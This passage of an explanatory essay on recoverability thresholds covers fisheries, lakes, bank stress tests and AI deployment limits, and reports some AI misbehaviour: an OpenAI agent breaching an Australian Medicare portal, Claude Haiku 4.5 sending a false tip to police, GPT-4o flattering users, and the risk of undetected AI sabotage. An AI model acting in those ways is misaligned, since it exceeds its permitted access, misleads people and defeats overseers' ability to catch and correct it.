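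Past success can make people underestimate that chance. Rogers rated its seven-phase network upgrade as high risk, but after the early phases went well, the company's risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating to low. Staff therefore did not have to run laboratory tests before the sixth phase, which brought down the network. Reliability can also make a failure worse. In *The enrichment paradox*, perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run because they never practise. An analyst who lowers the estimated probability of failure after several quiet years should also check whether s has fallen.

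*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) studies a choice like the port's between a risky and a cautious fishing policy, except that the environment can recover after a collapse. Suppose the cautious policy earns half as much as the risky one, and a degraded environment has a 20% chance of recovering in each period. By the paper's equations, the risky policy has the higher expected value whenever the chance of collapse is below about 14% a period, even for someone who cares equally about all future periods. If recovery is impossible, the answer depends on the discount rate, as it did for the port.

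In the paper, a policy is also "safe" if it never leads to the degraded state, and "sustainable" if the value people can expect stays above a chosen minimum in every state they eventually reach. The model has policies with every combination of optimal or not, safe or not, and sustainable or not. The three criteria agreed across about 45% of the possible parameter values. The model is too simple to decide any real policy question, but it shows that satisfying one criterion guarantees neither of the others.

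### When recovery relies on the failed system

Suppose the firm's training course for new case handlers runs on the same AI system as the agents. When the system fails, retraining stops too, and the firm cannot survive a permanent failure with any s below 100. With an s of 60, the backlog grows by 40 a day and reaches 1,000 in 25 days. Yet the barrier function above still gives a comfortable margin of 600, because it assumes that retraining continues.

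Facebook (2021) described an outage of this kind. A routine maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from each other and from the internet. The same failure broke many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Similarly, Rogers engineers reached their equipment through the network that had failed, and staff relied on it to talk to each other until the company sent out SIM cards from other operators.

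Viability theory and barrier functions can handle this if modellers make the available controls depend on what has failed. But they must know about the dependence, and a limit on s would never reveal it. Resilience engineering does best here because its practitioners ask people to rehearse. Facebook credits its "storm" drills, in which staff take services or whole regions offline, with helping it restart without further crashes, but it had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone network.

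An independent fallback is the obvious remedy, and it can be simple. *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (Kerner, 2026) reports that businesses turned to the telephone during Microsoft's outage in November 2026. A second AI supplier may be less reliable as a fallback. A firm that had switched from one chatbot to another on 3 September might have found both down, although ITWeb attributes that day's three failures to different causes, so they do not prove that the systems share a weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) extends the point to society, where people may keep the legal right to switch off a system but have no workable alternative to it. It recommends independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over.

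### When only some people recover

With an s of 37 the firm survives, but a client whose case arrives at the peak waits about nine days if staff take cases in order. That wait is a nuisance for most clients but could be a disaster for a family whose house has burned down. If 10 of the 100 daily cases are urgent, staff could handle those first without making any of them wait. The total backlog would be the same either way, so neither h nor a limit on s would distinguish the two outcomes.

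Barfuss and colleagues give a similar example from fishing. A collapsed stock may recover, but the fishers cannot earn an acceptable living in the meantime, so they leave before it does.

Any definition that relies on a total or an average fails here. Viability theory and barrier functions are the easiest to repair, because modellers can give urgent cases their own backlog and limit, though this adds a variable. A safe operating space needs the social minimum that Raworth proposed. In the model by Barfuss and colleagues, the cautious policy is always safe but is unsustainable if it earns less than people need. Resilience engineers are more likely to hear about the family because they talk to the people doing the work, but their general definitions do not specify whose recovery counts.

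### When small losses add up

Now suppose the firm has an s of 50, and the agents fail for five days in every thirty. These failures are too short for retraining, so each adds 250 cases to the backlog. Between failures the firm clears only 5 old cases a day, or 125 in all. The firm survives each failure, but it starts the next one with 125 more cases:

| Failure | Backlog when it starts | Margin h when it starts |
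|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 375 |
| 2 | 125 | 250 |
| 3 | 250 | 125 |
| 4 | 375 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | −125 |

The firm cannot survive the fifth failure if it is permanent, even though the backlog is only half the fatal level when the agents stop. A limit on s does not detect the problem, because s has stayed at 50 throughout. The barrier function includes the backlog, so it does detect it. A viability kernel shows the firm's position correctly at each moment, but if it allows for only one failure, it makes the firm's starting state look safer than it is.

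Meyer and colleagues found the same weakness in measures of distance. They compared two fish stocks that both settle 80 kilotonnes above their critical size when nobody fishes, and that recover equally fast from a very small loss. One grows faster at every size in between, so it can withstand larger or more frequent harvests. To capture this, Meyer and colleagues plot the size of each loss against the time between losses and draw the border between the patterns the stock survives and those that destroy it. The insurance firm could do the same for its outages. It needs to clear at least 10 old cases a day between failures to keep the backlog from growing over the thirty-day cycle.

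### When the system settles somewhere new

The firm may also survive by changing. Suppose it gives up some clients after the failure and from then on accepts 60 cases a day, which it handles with replacement agents from a new supplier. Its owners and remaining clients are content. Whether the firm has recovered depends on the definition.

Viability theory counts this as a recovery if the new state is acceptable, but some older measures do not. Bien and colleagues explain that basin stability originally measured whether a system returns to its former equilibrium, and they replace this with a return to an acceptable range. The resilience triangle has a worse problem because it adds up lost performance compared with normal, so if "normal" still means 100 cases a day, the total loss grows forever.

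The old limit on s also no longer applies. At 60 cases a day, with retraining at full speed, the worst backlog after a promptly noticed failure is (60 − s)²/4. Even with no trained staff this is only 900, so the firm no longer needs a reserve to survive such a failure. People have to recalculate a safe operating space when the conditions they based it on change. Resilience engineers are the most comfortable with this outcome, because they regard lasting adaptation as a form of resilience. But that view lets managers call any result a success, including abandoning 40 clients a day.

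### A combined definition

De Lara's recovery regimes already supply most of what a combined definition needs, because they can limit a recovery's duration, its cost or the number of times the system leaves the acceptable set. Adding the lessons of the hard cases gives

$$R = \{x_0 : \text{some } \lambda \in \Lambda \text{ gives } \tau_i(w) \le T_i \text{ and } C_i(w) \le L_i \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } w \in W\}$$

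W is the list of disturbances, including repeated ones. Λ contains the strategies that people could still carry out with the tools and information that survive the disturbance. For each affected group i, τ is the time after which its conditions stay acceptable for the rest of the period considered, and C is the loss it suffers in the meantime. T and L are the largest values of τ and C that the group can tolerate.

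For the insurance firm, W might contain two scenarios. In the first, a permanent failure goes unnoticed for five days and retraining is slow. In the second, a five-day failure occurs every thirty days. With no initial backlog and an s of 60, the permanent failure brings the backlog to exactly 1,000, so the firm barely survives. It can handle the repeated failures if it clears at least 8 old cases a day between them. It also needs a training course that runs without the AI system and a rule that staff take urgent cases first.

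If several staffing plans pass this test, the firm can use expected loss to choose among them. Ciriacy-Wantrup, De Lara, and Barfuss and colleagues all suggest this order. The firm might compare the cost of employing a larger reserve with the cost of paying another insurer to lend staff.

The definition still does not cover disturbances missing from W. Resilience engineering therefore remains a separate check, and the firm must judge how much spare capacity to keep for events nobody listed. People must also decide how long each group can wait and what it can bear. If no strategy satisfies every group, the definition gives no rule for choosing between the groups.

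Calculating the full set R would be difficult even for this small firm. Chen and colleagues note that the standard method typically cannot handle more than four variables, and the firm has five: the backlog of urgent cases, the backlog of ordinary cases, the staff's capacity, the retraining rate and the time since the failure. A more practical test is to write one recovery plan and simulate it against every disturbance on the list. If the plan works each time, the state is recoverable, assuming the model is right.

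## Locating a threshold before it is crossed

The insurance firm could calculate its threshold because the example included every number it needed. In real systems these numbers are rarely known, and often the clearest evidence of a threshold is a collapse, as with northern cod. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs. Engineers and regulators have also tested how a system recovers from shocks they choose.

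### Slower recovery from small shocks

Near some tipping points, a system takes longer to recover from small shocks. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Let x be a small departure from the level at which the system settles, and λ the rate at which the departure shrinks:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda x + \text{random shocks}$$

As λ falls towards zero, autocorrelation and variance both rise. Autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements, equals e^(−λΔt) for measurements taken Δt apart. It rises because less of each departure has disappeared by the next measurement. Variance is proportional to 1/λ, and it rises because new shocks arrive before the system has recovered from earlier ones. An observer can estimate both from a series of measurements, without a model of the system.

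Under the equation used earlier, for example, the fish stock can sustain a fixed catch of at most about 5.25 units a year. Any larger fixed catch eventually wipes it out.

| Catch per year | Level at which the stock settles | Level below which it collapses if the catch continues | Time to recover half of a small loss | Correlation between one year and the next | Variance, compared with no fishing |
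|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 1.7 years | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 94 | 37 | 2.3 years | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 86 | 52 | 4.0 years | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 78 | 63 | 9.5 years | 0.93 | 5.5 |

The signal is weak until the catch is close to the limit. With 30 yearly counts, an estimate of the correlation is typically off by about 0.1, which is as much as the correlation differs between a catch of 2 and a catch of 4.

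Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which also held 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more bass over two summers, and by late August 2009 the lake contained about 1,300 young bass as well. As the bass took over, the small fish declined, which disturbed the plankton they had fed on. The researchers tracked the algae by measuring chlorophyll every five minutes, and compared the results with a nearby lake that bass already dominated.

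In July 2009, the chlorophyll's recovery rate fell close to zero and its autocorrelation rose close to one. Its variance was also high for most of that summer. The two lakes did not become similar until August 2010, so the warning came more than a year before the change was complete.

This is good evidence that the signals can appear in nature, but Carpenter and colleagues created ideal conditions for finding them. They pushed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a second lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may be impractical for many ecosystems. The warning also appeared while the change was already under way, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed it, which is what a manager would most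 need to know.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues looked for the same signals in ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, 2026). Five had a mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Bees in a healthy colony keep the hive at a warm, steady temperature, so sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

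The researchers scored each signal by how often it was stronger in a colony that collapsed than in one that survived. Guessing would score 0.5. Autocorrelation scored 0.38 and variance 0.53. Average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, did best with 0.66, but an alarm based on it eventually went off in all ten hives, including those that survived. Ten colonies are too few for precise scores, but the signals also performed poorly in simulations, where a single year of data never produced a lasting, statistically significant warning, however often the researchers sampled it. A clear signal took more than four years to emerge, and mites can destroy a colony in one or two.

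Early warning signals can also fail for more general reasons. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that some systems shift with no detectable warning, and that random disturbances can be mistaken for critical slowing down if they are correlated over time. A large shock can also push a system over a threshold while it still recovers quickly from small ones. When a system has several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). Researchers who know when past collapses happened can choose measurements and filters that would have predicted them, but *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that the same choices may give false alarms or miss future collapses.

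The theory assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to keep up. This is a particular problem for the climate because greenhouse gases are rising quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean responds. In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) simulated a simple system under fast change and found that its variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after it had passed the tipping point.

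A late warning may still leave time to act. Suppose the port has a stock of 86 and raises its catch from 4 units a year to 6, which is past the tipping point of 5.25. If nothing changes, the stock will die out, but it will take about three decades to fall below 52. Until then, the port can save it just by going back to a catch of 4. Even a perfect warning of a tipping point would not locate the recoverability threshold, because the tipping point is a level of fishing, while the threshold depends on the stock and on what people can still do.

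Some studies also predict when a system will tip. Suppose an analyst has exact measurements of the stock's recovery rate at catches of 2 and 4, and the catch is now 4 and rising by 0.1 a year. The analyst would predict that the rate will reach zero in about 28 years if they assume it falls in a straight line, but in about 10 years if they assume it falls as a square root, as it does near the kind of tipping point researchers usually assume. The correct answer is 12 or 13 years. Lohmann explains that simple models of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat north, can follow either pattern. He warns that a forecast based on only one pattern hides much of the uncertainty. Noise in real data widens the range further.

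Even a genuine signal also doesn't show how large the coming change will be. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, include states in which only the northern or the southern part has collapsed. Scientists need a detailed model to tell a small change from a large one, but the signals were attractive because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, though he still thinks the signals can be useful when data, theory and realistic models are consistent. Slower recovery gives a manager good reason to investigate, but its absence is weak evidence of safety.

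### Searching many ecosystems at once

The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and his colleagues found little evidence in existing ecological experiments that thresholds are common. They combined 4,601 measurements, in 36 data sets, of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. The response changed as the pressure increased in 23 of the data sets. But only three had responses that spread out at higher pressure in a way that suggested a threshold, and none had responses that fell into two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems had jumped from one state to another.

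Hillebrand's group concluded that people should stop expecting to manage nature by thresholds and that safe operating spaces are unlikely to be measurable. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand argues that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models, partly because long, reliable records are rare.

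Other ecologists replied that combined data can hide thresholds. If ten lakes each turn murky suddenly, but at ten different levels of phosphorus, their average murkiness rises gradually as phosphorus increases. Hillebrand's group had similarly found in simulations that moderate random variation was enough to hide thresholds the researchers had built in. The result is therefore strong evidence against using thresholds from other ecosystems, but weak evidence that a particular lake has none.

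The critics also replied that limits can be based on how much change people will accept, without a threshold. They added that knowing about a possible threshold can make people more careful and more willing to cooperate. Experiments only partly support the second claim.

### How people behave when the threshold is uncertain

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. They could each buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the students proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

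| Threshold | Loss per student if the group falls short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. In the groups with an uncertain threshold, students pledged about 16 chips each but bought only about 8.

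The payoffs explain why. When the threshold is 150, a student's fair share is 15 chips. A student who refuses to buy the five expensive ones saves €5 but makes everyone, including themselves, lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best to buy 200 chips, but no member gains by paying for the expensive ones.

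By this reasoning, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the uncertain range is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with the same payoffs. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold was between 140 and 160, every group failed to avoid the loss.

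An early warning could help by narrowing the range during the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with groups of six over ten rounds. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. When groups knew the threshold was $120, 90% of them avoided the loss. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, their average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%. Narrowing the range to $84–156 halfway through the game did not help. When the warning narrowed it to $108–132, the chance was 61%, but with only ten groups per version, that improvement could be due to luck.

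People may also learn from a warning that they need to do more than they expected. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, groups of five expected to need about 100 tokens and learned halfway through that they would need about 150. The groups gave more, but only 28% to 36% reached 150, compared with 64% of groups that had known the target from the start.

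Players in these games risked small sums and had no way to punish each other, so the results do not show that real negotiations must fail. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which uses trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. The problem also arises only when actors decide independently. A port authority that controls the whole fleet decides for the group, and the cautious choice is better for the group.

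### Testing recovery directly

People can also apply a shock and see whether the system recovers. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2018) describes how to do this in a model. The analyst picks a set of possible shocks, simulates each one and records how long the system takes to return. The results include the smallest shock from which the system does not return within a set time. For example, an unfished stock of 100 units can lose 64 if the port needs it back at 50 within five years, or 80 if there is no time limit.

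Small shocks would not reveal either figure. Lundström compares three balls resting on stands that have the same shape near the ball but end at different distances from it. A gentle push moves all three the same way, but a harder push knocks only some off. Random testing can also miss a rare but fatal shock. If a system recovers from 300 randomly chosen shocks, up to 1% of such shocks could still be fatal, at 95% confidence.

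Bank stress tests work in a similar way. Regulators describe an imaginary recession and check whether each bank would still have enough capital. Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its assets and must keep at least 5%. If the recession would lower that capital ratio by 6 percentage points, the bank passes. In a reverse stress test, analysts start from failure and work out what would cause it. This gets closer to locating the threshold, which here is a loss of 7 points. Both tests cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. The test had examined its capital, but Dexia ran low on short-term funding.

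Software engineers can test the real system through fault injection, in which they deliberately switch off a server or delay messages and watch what happens. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Such tests can expose undocumented dependencies, and they measure actual recovery times. But engineers keep the faults small enough to be safe, so they usually learn only that the threshold lies somewhere beyond the faults they tested. Combinations of failures are also hard to cover, because a system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 possible groups of three.

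The insurance firm could run a drill in which it switches off its AI agents for a day and counts how many claims its staff settle by hand. If they settle 40, the firm could survive a permanent failure if retraining raises that number by 2 each day, but not if it raises it by only 1. One day is too short to measure that rate. Two weeks would be long enough, but even at the faster rate the firm would build up a backlog of 644 claims, nearly two thirds of the fatal level. It could reduce the risk by running the drill on a tenth of its claims with a tenth of its trained staff.

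Staff who expect a drill may do better than they would in a sudden failure, and the firm can end a drill by switching the agents back on. The result also goes out of date as unused skills fade, so the firm has to repeat the drill.

### Setting a margin without an exact threshold

When a threshold is uncertain, the margin has to cover several errors at once. Suppose biologists think the port's threshold is between 20 and 35 units. The worst expected shock kills 30 units, the survey may overstate the stock by 5, and the stock may lose another 4 before the port stops fishing. To be safe in the worst case, the port needs a measured stock of 35 + 30 + 5 + 4 = 74 units. A stock of 60, which seemed to have a margin of 40 above a threshold of 20, is 14 units short.

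Adding the worst cases together can be too cautious, because they rarely all occur at once. If the port can estimate how likely each error is, it can simulate many combinations and choose a stock that survives, say, 99% of them. This requires probabilities, but mostly for ordinary things like survey errors, for which records exist.

People tend to treat a published limit as a target. In the version of the 2012 experiment with a known threshold of 150 and a fixed loss, 83% of students proposed exactly 150 chips. No group bought more than 159, so every group would have failed if the true threshold had been 160. If the port announces that 35 units is the limit, the fleet may fish the stock down to 35, where the next bad year could destroy it. The port can instead announce that it will start cutting catches when the stock falls below 74, and cut them further as the stock declines. The fleet then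 has a reason to keep the stock well above 35.

An uncertain threshold is still useful if planning for the most cautious estimate sacrifices little. According to the equation for the fish stock, the port can catch about 5.2 units a year while keeping the stock at 74, as long as it stops fishing after a shock. That is only 1% less than the largest sustainable catch, so the port has little reason to settle whether the threshold is 20 or 35. If the threshold could be as high as 51, the port would need a stock of 90 and would have to give up 40% of its catch. It might then do better to pay for research that narrows the range, or to weigh the lost income against the risk of collapse.

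## Recoverability limits for AI deployment decisions

A company that trains a new AI model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and when to withdraw it. Most limits that companies and governments use for these decisions are based on how much computation went into the model, what it can do, or how much harm it might cause. Few cover how long it would take to undo the release and repair the damage.

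### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the limits now in use. A *compute threshold* is a set number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk. Developers can measure compute early and easily, but it predicts harm poorly, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models for closer inspection.

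A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A developer whose model reaches the threshold has to add safeguards before going ahead. Testing capabilities is easier than predicting harm, but the harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider this the best kind of limit in principle, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them.

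None of these limits includes a recovery time, but Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. They also describe a Dutch nuclear rule that departs from expected loss. It allows an accident that kills 10 people a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 100 people at most 1 in 10 million. Keeping expected deaths constant would allow 1 in a million for the larger accident, so the rule is ten times stricter. A regulator could likewise tolerate a much lower probability for failures that take longer to repair.

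Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) come closer to a recoverability limit in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because anyone with the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can run a copy. They therefore want a wider margin for published weights, such as a limit halfway to the skill of a human expert. They do not propose a time within which developers should be able to withdraw a model.

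Many experts support withdrawal in principle. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) collected ratings from 166 experts on 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Using capability thresholds to help decide when to roll back or shut down a released system scored 0.71, compared with 0.50 for using them to help decide when to pause development. Support for shutting down a system rose to 1.07 for "red lines", meaning capabilities unacceptable whatever the safeguards. But the survey did not cover how fast a shutdown should be, or what would happen to people who relied on the system.

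### Company policies and legal duties

Recoverability already affects which dangers OpenAI monitors most closely. To be tracked under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger has to meet five conditions, including that its harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". The company currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches Critical, the higher of two capability levels, OpenAI is supposed to halt the model's development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also describes monitoring that would catch malicious users "within an acceptable time frame", without giving a number of hours or days.

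OpenAI had to consider such a halt in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold but continued some smaller ones.

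According to the same post, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. These targets cover only the time it takes to stop a model inside the company, not the time before the monitor notices a problem or the time needed to repair the damage.

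Anthropic's first policy of this kind, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish regular reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

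The policy also recommends that developers show their AI systems will not commit sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. By this reasoning, quicker detection can make some harm recoverable. But the policy sets no deadline for withdrawing a released model or for restoring what its users depended on.

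European rules provide for withdrawing AI models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, though it is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Before releasing a model, developers who follow the code must compare each systemic risk with limits they set in advance and quantify their safety margin, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models, including through recalls, from 2 August 2026.

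The code also gives a developer two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they don't speed up detection. Recalls are also limited, because they remove a dangerous product without replacing the service it provided.

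### Building a recovery-time limit

Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses an AI model, running on the developer's computers, to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. To set a recoverability limit, the developer and the pharmacies first have to name the *function* they want to protect, which here is reliably checking every prescription before the patient receives the medicine. If they defined the function as keeping the model online, restarting a faulty model would count as a recovery even if its checks were still unreliable.

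They then list the *disturbances* that could interrupt this function. The developer's computers could fail, an update could make the model miss some combinations, or the developer might have to withdraw the model because criminals were misusing it.

The *fallback* is for pharmacists to check prescriptions themselves with older software. It needs an *owner*, such as the pharmacy chain's safety director, who can call in staff without waiting for the developer's permission.

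The *recovery time* R is the total time needed to detect the failure, decide what to do, stop the cause and restore the function:

$$R = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{restore}}$$

Let H be the time from the start of the failure until the harm becomes irrecoverable. The rule is to deploy the model only while R is less than H.

Suppose patients can wait three days for their medicine before some of them suffer lasting harm, so H is 72 hours. If the model goes offline, the pharmacies notice within an hour, decide what to do within three more, and need a day to bring in enough staff. R is then 28 hours, so the pharmacies can recover in time. If drills show that bringing in staff sometimes takes three days, the pharmacies should use that figure, which raises R to 76 hours, and the model fails the test.

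An update that makes the model miss dangerous drug combinations is harder to deal with. A patient could be seriously hurt on the first day, while the pharmacies might need weeks to notice a pattern. Withdrawing the model would come too late for that patient, so the pharmacies need a check that catches errors before the medicine leaves the shop, such as running the older software alongside the model.

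Some misuse leaves developers no time to recover. For example, once somebody has copied instructions for a biological weapon, the developer can't take them back by shutting down the model. A recovery-time limit that covered such misuse would, like any strict limit, forbid almost every release, so developers have to rely on prevention and cap the remaining risk. Capability and risk thresholds suit these cases better, and a recovery-time limit is most useful for failures that people can still correct.

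### When usage keeps doubling

A release that is easy to undo at first can become much harder to undo as more people depend on it. Suppose the pharmacies have enough trained staff to check 80,000 prescriptions a day without the model. At launch the model checks 1,000 a day, and this number doubles every 30 days. After a failure starts, it takes 60 days to detect it, decide to withdraw the model and move all the pharmacies back to the fallback.

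If M is the number of prescriptions the fallback can handle each day, N the number the model checks now, and d the doubling time, the time until usage outgrows the fallback is

$$H = d\,\log_2\frac{M}{N}$$

The condition that R is less than H then becomes

$$N < M \times 2^{-R/d}$$

At launch H is about 190 days, so the pharmacies have plenty of time to withdraw the model. After 130 days the model checks 20,000 prescriptions a day, and H has fallen to 60 days. If a failure starts after that, there will be more prescriptions than the staff can check by the time the model is withdrawn. When usage reaches 40,000 prescriptions a day, the fallback still looks twice as large as necessary, but if a failure starts that day, usage will have reached 160,000 by the time the pharmacies have withdrawn the model.

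The table shows the highest daily usage at which the pharmacies could still recover from a new failure:

| Recovery time | Usage doubles every 15 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 58,000 | 68,000 | 76,000 |
| 30 days | 20,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 |
| 60 days | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 90 days | 1,250 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

These figures assume that usage keeps growing until the withdrawal is complete. A developer can raise the limit by refusing new customers and extra usage as soon as it suspects a problem. If it does so after 30 of the 60 days, only the first 30 days of growth count, and the limit rises from 20,000 to 40,000. A developer that can't withdraw a model quickly can therefore make deployment safer by controlling how fast usage grows. The limit falls if the pharmacists get out of practice, as the insurance firm's staff did.

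The calculation also leaves out people hurt before the withdrawal is complete. If a faulty update arrives when usage is 20,000 a day, the model will check about 2.6 million prescriptions over the next 60 days. If the fault seriously injures one patient per 100,000 prescriptions, about 26 patients will be seriously injured. Some of them may not recover even though the pharmacies can, so the pharmacies also have to decide how much expected harm they can accept.

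### How long detection and withdrawal take

Two incidents from 2026 suggest that detection and reporting can take months. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not begin its own response before September. Usage that doubled every 30 days, as in the pharmacy example, would grow eightfold in three months.

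In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Neither case gives a full recovery time, because nobody had to replace a service that customers relied on. The delays were also probably longer than average, since an incident that staff stop within minutes attracts less attention. But they show that a developer can't assume it will notice a failure quickly just because the model runs on its own computers. OpenAI acknowledges that until the summer of 2026 its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. Its new 30-minute targets are far shorter than these delays, but the 30 minutes start only when the monitor flags something.

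Visible failures can be much quicker to fix. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused the model to flatter users excessively. Users could see the problem in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI had kept the previous version as a working fallback. It began restoring that version on 28 April, which took about a day.

Users can also resist the withdrawal of a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

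This is good evidence that users may object to losing a model, but weak evidence about withdrawals for safety. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with what it considered a better product and had not declared it dangerous, so restoring it had few drawbacks for the company. The rollback in April met no comparable protest. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite further complaints, so the resistance only delayed the withdrawal by six months. Even a few days' delay could matter in an emergency, so a developer should settle in advance who can order a withdrawal and what evidence they need.

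### Releases that are easier or harder to undo

The way a developer releases a model largely determines how much of the release it can later undo:

| Type of release | What the developer can stop | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access for a limited group | All access, usually quickly | A few users who need a fallback |
| Hosted model open to everyone | All access, unless thieves have copied the weights | Information that users have already obtained, and customers without a fallback |
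| Open weights | Further downloads from its own site | Every existing copy, including altered ones |
| Model embedded in a critical service | The model, but perhaps not without interrupting the service | An urgent need for a replacement |

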